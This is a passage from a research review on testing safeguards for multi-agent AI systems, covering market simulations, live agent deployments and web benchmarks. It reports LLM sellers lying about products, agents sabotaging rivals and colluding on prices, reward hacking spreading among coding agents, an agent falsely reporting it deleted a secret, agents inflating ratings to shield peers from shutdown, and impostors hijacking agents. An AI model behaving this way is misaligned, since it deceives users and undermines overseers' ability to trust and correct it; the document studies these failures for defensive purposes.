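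That makes the benchmark suitable for testing rules about the directory of sites. A tester could change how the directory describes or orders the sites, or reserve some places for small ones, and see whether citations spread across more sites. The tester would also have to measure the quality of the reports, because several of the sites that lost citations were homework-help services such as Brainly and Quizlet, and losing them may be an improvement. The benchmark can't show whether popular sites become more dominant over time, because each query starts afresh. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes studying this with repeated simulations in which users' past experience affects where they go next.

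### Ratings and deposits in an online shop

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where sellers have a strong incentive to lie, whereas the sites in AgentWebBench have none. In the simulation, called TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. The platform fixes the prices, and only the seller knows a product's quality before the sale.

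| What the seller makes and advertises | Cost | Price | Worth to the buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

In the first version of the market, buyers give each purchase a thumbs up or down, and the totals become public after a delay. Sellers can "re-enter" the market, which wipes their record. The second version adds warrants. A seller may stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer who received something worse can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If the probability of a challenge is p, a fraudulent sale under warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p exceeds 25%.

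To see which weaknesses sellers would exploit, Lei and colleagues interviewed them every round, without letting the interviews enter the sellers' memory.

| Weakness | How a seller exploits it | Sellers who chose to |
|---|---|---|
| The market ends | Cheats in the last round | 100% |
| Sellers can reset their identity | Drops a bad record and starts again | 63% |
| New sellers have no record | Cheats before any ratings appear | 43% |
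| All ratings count equally | Builds a reputation with low prices, to use later | 23% |
| Ratings appear late | Cheats during the delay | 16% |

The questions were rather leading. The one about identity included the claim that the seller's past fraud had led to many bad reviews, whether or not it had. The sellers' behavior is better evidence. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller.

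Warrants seemed to work well:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Fraudulent units sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

However, the comparison between warrants and ratings is not fair. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale in every round, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a version with scarcer demand. In the current version, sellers under ratings alone earn the most by cheating on every sale, and they gain nothing by resetting their identities. They probably did so because they were told in the prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

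It is also unclear whether the warrants were ever enforced. The 14 fraudulent sales, at $6 each, earned $84, which is the dishonest profit that Lei and colleagues report. Any lost stake should have lowered that figure. The buyers' total likewise matches what they would have gained with no successful challenges. Either the published totals leave out the stakes, or the dishonest sellers sold their goods without a warrant, or buyers didn't challenge them. In the last two cases, the existence of warrants changed how sellers behaved even though nobody paid a penalty. A third arm, with warrants that the prompt describes but the platform never enforces, would help separate the effect of describing warrants from the effect of enforcing them.

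In further runs, sellers could talk to one another and began with a message about rising fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With warrants, fraud fell to zero under the fee message and to one unit under the debt message. Under the price-war message it was 8.0 units, against 9.8 with ratings only. The platform still fixed the prices, so no margin shrank, and the runs did not test Lei and colleagues' view that warrants protect less when margins shrink. The higher fraud under the price-war message could also be due to chance, since each condition had five runs and the standard deviation was about eight units. With ratings only, fraud was below ten units under all three messages, compared with 45.8 in the runs without messages. Letting sellers talk, or the messages themselves, may therefore have reduced fraud more than the warrants did.

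### What each environment can test

In all three environments, one research team runs every agent. They differ in the kind of authority they imitate.

| | Magentic Marketplace | AgentWebBench | TruthMarketTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs the agents | A platform that carries all messages | Each site governs its own agent | A platform that sets prices and rules |
| Controls a tester can attach | Search rules, held offers, filters, ratings, refunds | Directory rules, access rules, limits on requests | Ratings, warrants, fees for a new identity |
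| Can an agent fake an identity? | Possibly, but no experiment tries it | No, the 100 sites are fixed | No, each seller has one identity at a time |
| Can an agent shed its identity? | It would gain nothing, because there are no records | No | Yes, by re-entering the market |

AgentWebBench comes closest to the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, which have no common authority. But its sites can't be impostors, so it leaves out one of the main dangers of these environments.

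### Tests of identity and reputation

There are few published tests of identity and reputation systems among agents, and none appears to compare the same market with and without an identity check. Theory gives good reason to run that comparison. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once, abandon its name and start again. Cheating pays if the immediate gain exceeds the future business lost plus the cost of starting again, and a deposit adds to what the agent can lose. A good reputation can discourage cheating because it is worth keeping, but it can also encourage cheating because it brings in larger sums to steal. Deposits also make honest work more expensive.

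*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates false identities most directly. Twelve sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers, and one fraudster secretly runs three, six or nine of the sellers. When an identity's rating falls below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fraudster replaces that identity with a new one, which starts at 0.8. The fraudster took less than 5% of revenue with three false sellers and 10% to 17% with nine. With nine, trade also fell from about ten bids per step to six as buyers grew wary. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the false ones averaged 0.4 to 0.5, so the ratings were informative.

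It is harder to tell whether buyers used it, because Karten and colleagues planned runs with ratings hidden as well as visible but report only the results with visible ratings. They also tested a prompt that told buyers to be sceptical, which reduced the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% with six false sellers, but that is a safeguard inside the agent. A test of an identity control could use the same market and lower newcomers' rating from 0.8, or charge for each new identity. The test would have to include honest newcomers, since both measures make it harder for them to find a first customer.

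*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a rating system on records of 66 million real payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. A seller can easily inflate a simple count of its customers by creating false buyers and paying itself. Anduin instead gives weight to a stranger's purchases only to the extent that the stranger has also paid sellers the buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has paid $10 to a data service, and a stranger has paid $4 to the same service and $50 to a new one. In the basic version, the stranger's purchase from the new service counts for $4, the smallest of the three payments. A fraudster who controlled both the stranger and the new service would get the $50 back, but would lose the $4 paid to the honest data service.

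Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings from the researchers' method cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends what similar buyers use. For 23.6% of buyers, the best version of the method gave its top rank to the seller the buyer tried next, compared with 3.7% when sellers were ranked by number of customers. The method assumes that the fraudster doesn't already own a seller the buyer trusts, and it predicts what buyers will choose, which may differ from what is good. An attack could also still be affordable, since the average buyer in the full data spent about $37, and 20% of that is about $7. Because the test replays old payments, it can't show how fraudsters or buyers would adapt.

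A different question is whether a bad rating makes a seller's agent behave better. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, put 30 sellers in a market where they could invent product features. Even with an instruction to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features that sellers added under competitive pressure were false. The platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, so it lowers a seller's rating by:

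penalty = c × (1 + λ × current rating) × (complaint rate − allowance)

Sellers face no penalty if complaints are below the allowance, which the researchers set at about 7.5%, a little above the rate of mistaken complaints. The λ term makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers check those sellers' claims less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under the five other penalties tested. This result is encouraging, but a formula generated the complaints, and real ones may be less regular.

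The penalty alone hardly changed how much the sellers lied. They lied less only when a falling rating also triggered a note reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what they had done. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed models. A generic note given at the same moments that didn't mention reputation, penalties or honesty had almost no effect. Ratings can therefore protect buyers by steering them to other sellers, but a platform shouldn't count on ratings to make sellers' agents more honest, because those agents belong to other people and may contain no such reminder. The sellers also couldn't change their names, so the experiment doesn't test the easiest way to escape a bad rating.

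*BazaarBench* (2026) has some of the features needed for the missing test of an identity check. It simulates a resale market with 100 agents for 30 days and records each item's owner and condition, which gives the tester a ground truth. The tester can then copy the whole market at day 30, including every agent's history, and run each copy for another seven days. One copy could let banned sellers return under new names, while another ties each name to a verified owner. Because both copies would start with the same sellers, goods and histories, comparing them would take fewer runs than comparing separate markets.

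## Experiments with live agents in shared workspaces

Agents in a simulated marketplace choose from a short list of actions, such as searching, making offers and paying. In a live workspace, they can run programs, edit files, send email and keep notes for later, and they may work alongside other agents for days. Some teams are already very large. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes 1,000 agents that shared a database while reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

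Testing in a live workspace can uncover ways around a control that a simulation's designer would not have thought to include. But it is hard to restart several days of work from exactly the same point, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure or whether a safeguard would have stopped it.

### Two weeks with six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, deployed six agents for two weeks using OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to chat, memory and other tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and could rewrite its instructions. Each had an owner, the person with authority over it. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

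The paper describes eleven cases. Agents often obeyed strangers, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they kept talking for at least nine days. One of them also reported that it had deleted a secret when it had only disabled its own email program. On another occasion, it adopted rules from a document that an outsider could edit, then passed the document to a different agent without being asked.

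In the most useful case for testing controls, a researcher took the name of an agent's owner in a chat channel. The agent noticed that the account number was different and refused to obey. When the same researcher opened a new private channel under that name, the agent accepted the impostor and followed instructions to delete its own files. A simulation with only the first channel would have missed this failure. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, but they did not test this.

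The study can't show how often such failures happen. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The paper describes five failed attempts in detail, but 11 out of 16 is not a failure rate, because an attack counts as one case whether it works on the first try or the fiftieth. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they wanted to show that the vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example.

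The cases also affected one another. One agent had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and a later attack exploited its efforts to make amends. The team upgraded OpenClaw partway through, after many scheduled tasks had failed to run. People started most of the agents' actions and sometimes misread what was happening. In one incident, two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, so their owner shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

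### Separating agents or cutting their communication

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which the company set the task and, in most cases, could repeat it. The experiments mainly measure how agents behave without a safeguard, but several are relevant to whether agents should work separately.

In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With the model Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million.

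However, the independent agents had instructions to search only the core code, and about half of the group's findings were elsewhere. In the core code alone, the group found roughly five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. So the experiment gives little reason to think that separating the agents reduced their efficiency, but restricting where they looked probably reduced it a good deal. The experiment also can't show what the reviews contributed, because there was no group without them.

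Agents are harder to separate when their work overlaps. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, the groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game. Most changes from Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did become part of the game, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked together on the same files and still had a high success rate.

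A rule that gives each agent exclusive files might therefore reduce conflicts. But every group produced a bad game, whatever share of its changes was merged, so a tester would also have to measure the quality of the product. Anthropic tried assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive, and neither made much difference. Both were only prompt instructions, so the result doesn't show whether enforced roles would help.

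Separate agents can also make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about one in 20,000. Limiting the request rate seems an obvious control. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but does not report comparing either remedy with the uncontrolled version.

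Cutting off communication between agents also seems to be a weak defence against collusion. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all sellers paid the same wholesale price. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too. It may be, but sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, and Anthropic doesn't report how far prices were above cost. The forced price cut that Tran and Yu used would help show whether the sellers were punishing competition.

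### Making agents more sceptical

Two of Anthropic's experiments test opposite failures of trust. In the first, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate. The agent isn't warned, but because the reports overlap, it can notice when one scout keeps contradicting the others. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

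In the second, groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favour the wrong option, but each decisive fact is known to only one agent. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

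Anthropic argues that a general increase in scepticism can't fix both problems, because it might help in the first experiment but could make the second problem worse if agents dismissed the one colleague who knew something important. It did not test telling agents to be more sceptical. Mythos 5 did best on both tasks, so the two abilities can improve together, but testers should still use both tasks to evaluate any control on trust. For example, a public record of each source's accuracy might expose the lying scout but lead agents to ignore a newcomer who has the decisive fact.

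### Agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine in a different programming language, and none had any information about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by stopping their programs or disabling their accounts. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent forcing the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

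An episode's final outcome omits much of what happened. In some of the episodes that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent had first locked out its rivals and later let them back in. In others, the agents held a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, so a truce can leave two of three users without what they asked for. A tester should also count acts of sabotage during the episode and check whether the agents consulted their users.

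The agents could do this much damage because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. Two natural controls to test would be removing those rights and letting only one agent at a time change the live program. Anthropic's results provide a baseline for such tests, but the company did not publish a version of the experiment with restricted rights.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes much closer to testing safeguards directly. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance.

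The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions forbade them to tailor the code to the tests. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report that test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

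Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In live teams, 94% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Some of this gap could be due to the problems, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid made a fairer comparison by controlling what was in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1.

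The wording of the acceptance rule also affected how often agents cheated. When lone agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and did not read that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

### Does rejecting a cheat stop it?

Vaid tested this by having an AI reviewer read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In other experiments, where Vaid assigned the labels automatically, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

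Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. Rejection clearly isn't enough to stop agents from trying to cheat, although 34% is well below the rates of 94% to 96% for accepted cheats. These figures come from different experiments, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the reviewer can still be useful for blocking cheats. If it judged the 59 new cheats as accurately as the first 172, it would probably let none of them through. Testers need to report both attempted and accepted cheats, because a control can block cheats without stopping agents from attempting them.

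The tester also needs to measure the reviewer's false alarm rate. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that code review reduced the number of cheating solutions delivered, but that separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

Vaid tried several other changes to what agents saw. The results below are all for GPT-5.6 Luna.

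| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| A note saying that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, next to an accepted cheat | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |

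The warnings in the chat worked best, but they were much less effective once the record labelled the cheat as accepted. With that label, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% who saw the same warning without the label. A platform would therefore do better to hold new work back until other agents have had a chance to object.

Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy cheats. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is allowed, and it also shows agents a method that works. Labeling a cheat "rejected" removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Vaid proposes next testing the deletion of rejected cheats from the record, which would remove the method as well.

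Another possible control is to replace an agent after it has seen a cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Suspending only the original cheater may not be enough, because in Hu and colleagues' experiments, cheating on hard tasks sometimes continued down a chain of agents after that agent had left.

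The results depend heavily on the model. When an accepted cheat was visible, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) similarly reports that, in an informal check of the coding agent Claude Code, none of 200 runs copied a planted, approved cheat, but none removed it either. Hu and colleagues tested two other kinds of cheat and found almost the reverse ranking of companies. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheats in 15% to 85% of submissions, depending on the cheat and the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. Platform operators therefore can't assume that a model that resisted one cheat will resist another.

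### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no submission had a label. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

That comparison supports spread from neighbour to neighbour, but it doesn't rule out other causes. On one programming problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In that first round, at most six agents per network, about 3% of those being measured, could have seen the planted cheat, so most of the early cheats must have had another cause. Vaid's follow-up experiment suggests that one cause was seeing honest teammates fail. When agents saw six honest teammates fail,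 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

The evidence on the safeguard is less open to confounding, because Vaid decided which networks would get warnings. Cheating reached 12% after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Judging by the published counts, this comparison rests on only four networks of each kind, even though the 12 networks supply nearly half of the study's 20,111 agents, a total that counts each agent again in every round. On a second programming problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, so those results can't show whether warnings reduce cheating.

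### Agents that report other agents

The warnings in Vaid's experiments were part of the design, but Google DeepMind found that some agents object without being told to, in a case study Vaid credits to Paglieri and colleagues. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They could send messages, post on a public board and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof that passed the grader.

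Within an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately. One of them then discovered a flaw in the grader. The method for exploiting it spread through the library, and 27 minutes later the agents had used it to get credit for all the remaining problems. Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed, 9 cheated readily, and 5 cheated after first refusing. The other 24 objected by warning their peers, filing complaints, organising a boycott or asking for the cheaters to lose their credit.

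This is encouraging evidence that peers can detect cheating, but it doesn't show that peer reporting works as a control. The complaints went to a channel that nobody monitored during the run, and Vaid points out that the agents had no tools to stop the spread. The cheats also entered the library as accepted work, and in Vaid's own experiments, warnings had the least effect in that situation. At least one agent that changed its mind had concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff.

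A proper test would compare an unmonitored channel with one where a confirmed report freezes the library and removes the bad proofs. The tester would measure how many problems the cheats took with each channel and how long a report took to have an effect, since 27 minutes leaves little time for a person to investigate. The test would also need to include false reports. After the main two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had mistaken an impostor for its owner sent an invented accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. In another case, two agents confirmed each other's judgement about an identity. A rule requiring two reports would not have helped there, because both agents had relied on the same possibly compromised account.

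Agents may also fail to report at all. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a study of seven models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The study suggests that a supervising agent may inflate its rating of another agent if a low rating could lead to that agent's shutdown. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that some critics attribute this result to the experiment's setup.

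Reports also depend on honest agents being able to see the misconduct. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report it. One possible reason is that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. In DeepMind's experiment, every agent could read the library, which let the cheat spread but also let other agents discover it. Hiding suspicious work from everyone could therefore weaken peer reporting.

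### Moving from a case to a tested safeguard

These studies provide different kinds of evidence about a safeguard.

| | Case study | Controlled experiment | Network experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* | Vaid's edited records | Vaid's networks with and without warnings |
| What counts as one observation | One incident | One agent with a chosen record | One whole network |
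| What it can prove | That a safeguard can fail | That a safeguard changes agents' behaviour, and by how much | That a safeguard slows the spread through a group |
| What it leaves open | How often it fails, and whether a fix works | Whether the effect lasts once agents influence each other | Which contacts mattered, and whether other groups would respond alike |

DeepMind's experiment had 100 agents, but it is still mainly a case study of peer reporting because it did not include a version in which anyone acted on the reports. Anthropic's repeated episodes give failure rates, but none included a safeguard for comparison.

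A tester could use all three designs in turn. To study the impostor, the tester would next restore many copies of the same agent, with the same memory, and try the impersonation with and without a check on the account number. Half of the attempts should come through a new channel. Some should come from genuine owners who have lost their accounts, because two agents in *Agents of Chaos* accepted no other proof of identity from a supposed owner. If the check stops impostors without locking out too many owners, the tester can add it to a network of agents and measure whether one deceived agent still passes harmful instructions to the others.

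## Why the open web is hard to turn into a benchmark

In nearly all experiments so far, one research team ran every agent or at least owned the workspace the agents shared. On the open web, a customer's agent deals with websites and agents that belong to strangers. To test a control for this setting, researchers can send agents to live websites, which are realistic but change constantly, block bots and serve people who never agreed to be in an experiment. They can also build copies, which start from the same state every time but are simpler than the originals and slowly become outdated.

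### Live websites

Most of the evidence about live sites comes from benchmarks for single web agents, which operate a browser for one user. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that when researchers ran two popular ones, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager outdated. *WebForge* (2026) cites a related benchmark in which 12% of sampled tasks expired within a year. The blocking will probably get worse, as *TimeWarp* (2026) also predicts.

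Whether a site blocks an agent can depend on how the agent presents itself. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchant sites with two programs that openly identified themselves as bots. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (19%). Among the 35 travel sites, the share was 43%. Three of the four large merchants it examined more closely blocked the identified bots from the pages with offers but let in an AI assistant that worked in a person's ordinary browser.

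This could badly distort a test of identity checks. If hoarding falls after a rule requires booking agents to identify themselves, the reason may be that hoarders became accountable, or that websites blocked every agent that obeyed the rule.

Live sites are even harder to use as benchmarks when the control covers many parties. All arms of a test should start with the same free tables, but the tester can't reset a real restaurant's bookings for a Friday night. Real diners would also lose their tables in the arm without the control. The tester usually can't apply the control either, because a booking limit across 20 restaurants works only if all 20 enforce it. Other people's agents use the same sites, and if half of the hoarding comes from agents the tester doesn't know about, there is no ground truth to score the control against.

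### Copies

The WebHarbor team built copies of 153 websites, many with working logins, bookings and payments. Resetting a copy takes about seven seconds. Building them took 57 people and their coding agents about five months. People had to check the copies because, of the 26 made in a pilot, 13 had visual defects and 14 had features that were broken or too shallow.

Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points higher on the copies than on the live sites, and they ranked in the same order on both. This is decent evidence that copies can show which agent is better, although four agents would end up in the same order by chance one time in 24. The copies were less accurate about the size of the differences between agents. The best agent led GPT-5.1 by 18 points on the live sites but by only 4 on the copies. The size of a difference matters when testing a control, because the control has to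 prevent enough harm to justify the work it disrupts.

Copies can also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra completed about 95% of WebHarbor's test tasks according to an AI judge, and 83% to 87% according to the benchmark's scripted checks. Such high scores make the benchmark less useful for ranking the best agents but more useful for testing controls. If agents rarely fail to use a booking form, a drop in completed bookings is more likely to be due to the control being tested.

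The copies lack the other parties. A copied restaurant site has no rival diners and no owner who raises the cancellation fee after a bad week. It also lacks the original's bot defences, which are themselves controls. *WebHarbor* replaces some live features, such as real-time tickers, with approximations or fixed content. This matters because agents in a market affect each other largely through changing prices and availability. A tester can add all of this, as AgentWebBench did with its 100 site agents, but these stand-ins are based on guesses that become outdated along with the pages.

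### Better records and tighter rules for single agents

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to score agents on copies of websites. Released in September, it has six mock sites, including a marketplace, a rail ticket service and a hotel search. Each page logs events, such as an agent adding two items to a basket. Each task lists the log entries that must appear, so scoring doesn't require an AI judge. In one rail task, an agent that buys the wrong type of ticket meets six of the seven conditions but scores zero.

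The benchmark can also change one part of the interface at a time. For example, an agent may have to pick a date from a pop-up calendar in one version of a task and type it into a box in another, with the same instructions and success conditions. Of the 152 tasks, 65 are originals and 87 are variants, and 82 of the variants change exactly one element. Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet published separate results for originals and variants, so the effect of these changes is unknown.

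Their results show that an agent's own report can be a poor measure of success. They tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, once each. With one piece of software, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing every task, but the log confirmed only 59% of the tasks. With another, it reported finishing 64% of the tasks, and the log confirmed 63%.

Both ideas would carry over to many agents. A log written by the sites would show every booking, cancellation and refusal, whatever the agents claimed. A tester could also vary one feature of a control, such as the wording of a refusal, and keep the rest of the market fixed. But each WebPageBench task runs in its own isolated copy of a site, so one agent can never take the last ticket from another. Agents in a market would have to share a copy. The scoring would also have to account for the order of events, which it now mostly ignores,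 because that order determines who got the last table and whether a block came in time.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, March 2026) keeps the live sites and tightens the rules. It audits the 643 tasks of the original WebVoyager. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates, many of which had passed, and about 15% asked for facts that a model might already know or find with a simple search. Developers had handled outdated and difficult tasks differently. One removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although many were only difficult. Another changed a task from finding a five-star recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars.

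The new version has 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets any dates relative to the day of the test. Two people judge every result against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time. Automatic judges disagreed with people on 20% to 40% of the original benchmark's results.

OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, completed 68.6% of the new tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, so the gap doesn't show how inflated the old figure was. Operator's success ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website, so testing a control on a single site could give a very unrepresentative result.

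The relative dates and written criteria would work just as well with many agents, but the rule for retries would not. It lets a tester repeat a task after a site outage, a rate limit or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), because these have little to do with an agent's ability. In a test of a control, the rate limit may be the control being tested, and repeating the tasks it stopped would remove its effect from the results. A tester also can't repeat one agent's task after 99 others have reacted to what that agent did. Human judging would also take a lot of work. A test with three arms, 30 runs per arm and 100 agents per run produces 9,000 individual records, which would need 18,000 judgements if two people judged each record.

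### Benchmarks that score the wrong thing

A benchmark can give repeatable results that are still wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such errors. It covers whether only an agent with the relevant skill can complete a task, and whether a passing score means that the agent completed it. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the scoring of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. The flaws caused errors of up to 100%, in relative terms, in agents' measured performance.

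An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline section of τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench used in several tests of checkpoints. In those tasks, the customer asked for something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome was an unchanged database. A checkpoint that blocked every change would presumably also score 38% without applying the rules. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the tests instead of doing the jobs.

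Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. If a website changed halfway through a comparison of agents with and without a control, a useless control could look effective or a good one harmful.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems by running nine models on nine benchmarks and using a language model to search many of the logs for suspicious agent behaviour. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which sets research tasks on the web, agents found the answer in an online copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. The search also revealed that an agent supplied with τ-bench had examples from the test in its instructions, so Kapoor and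 colleagues had to discard those runs, which had cost about $1,000.

Eight cases are few, but looking things up could distort the results more when the benchmark tests a control. An agent that hoards bookings might find the published benchmark, learn how many bookings trigger a penalty, and make one fewer. The tester can prevent this in a sealed environment but not on the live web.

A single success rate can also hide how bad a failure was. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. A control meant to prevent leaks would succeed if it made the agent decline instead, but the score wouldn't change.

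### Many organisations and no common record

Testing a single web agent requires the website to cooperate with the test, or at least tolerate it. When a test involves agents from different organisations, the tester also loses access to much of the experiment.

Companies usually keep their agents' prompts private. If a restaurant's agent refuses a booking, an outside tester can't tell whether it was following instructions, responding to the control or malfunctioning. The tester also can't check that the restaurant used the same prompt in every arm of the experiment, or make some of the agents hoard.

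The models behind the agents can also change, sometimes without the agents' owners noticing. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that hosts models, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to different hosts, could by default send successive requests to differently compressed versions of the same model. Alternating between the arms of a test would spread such changes more evenly across them, but the result would then apply to a mixture of models that nobody could recreate.

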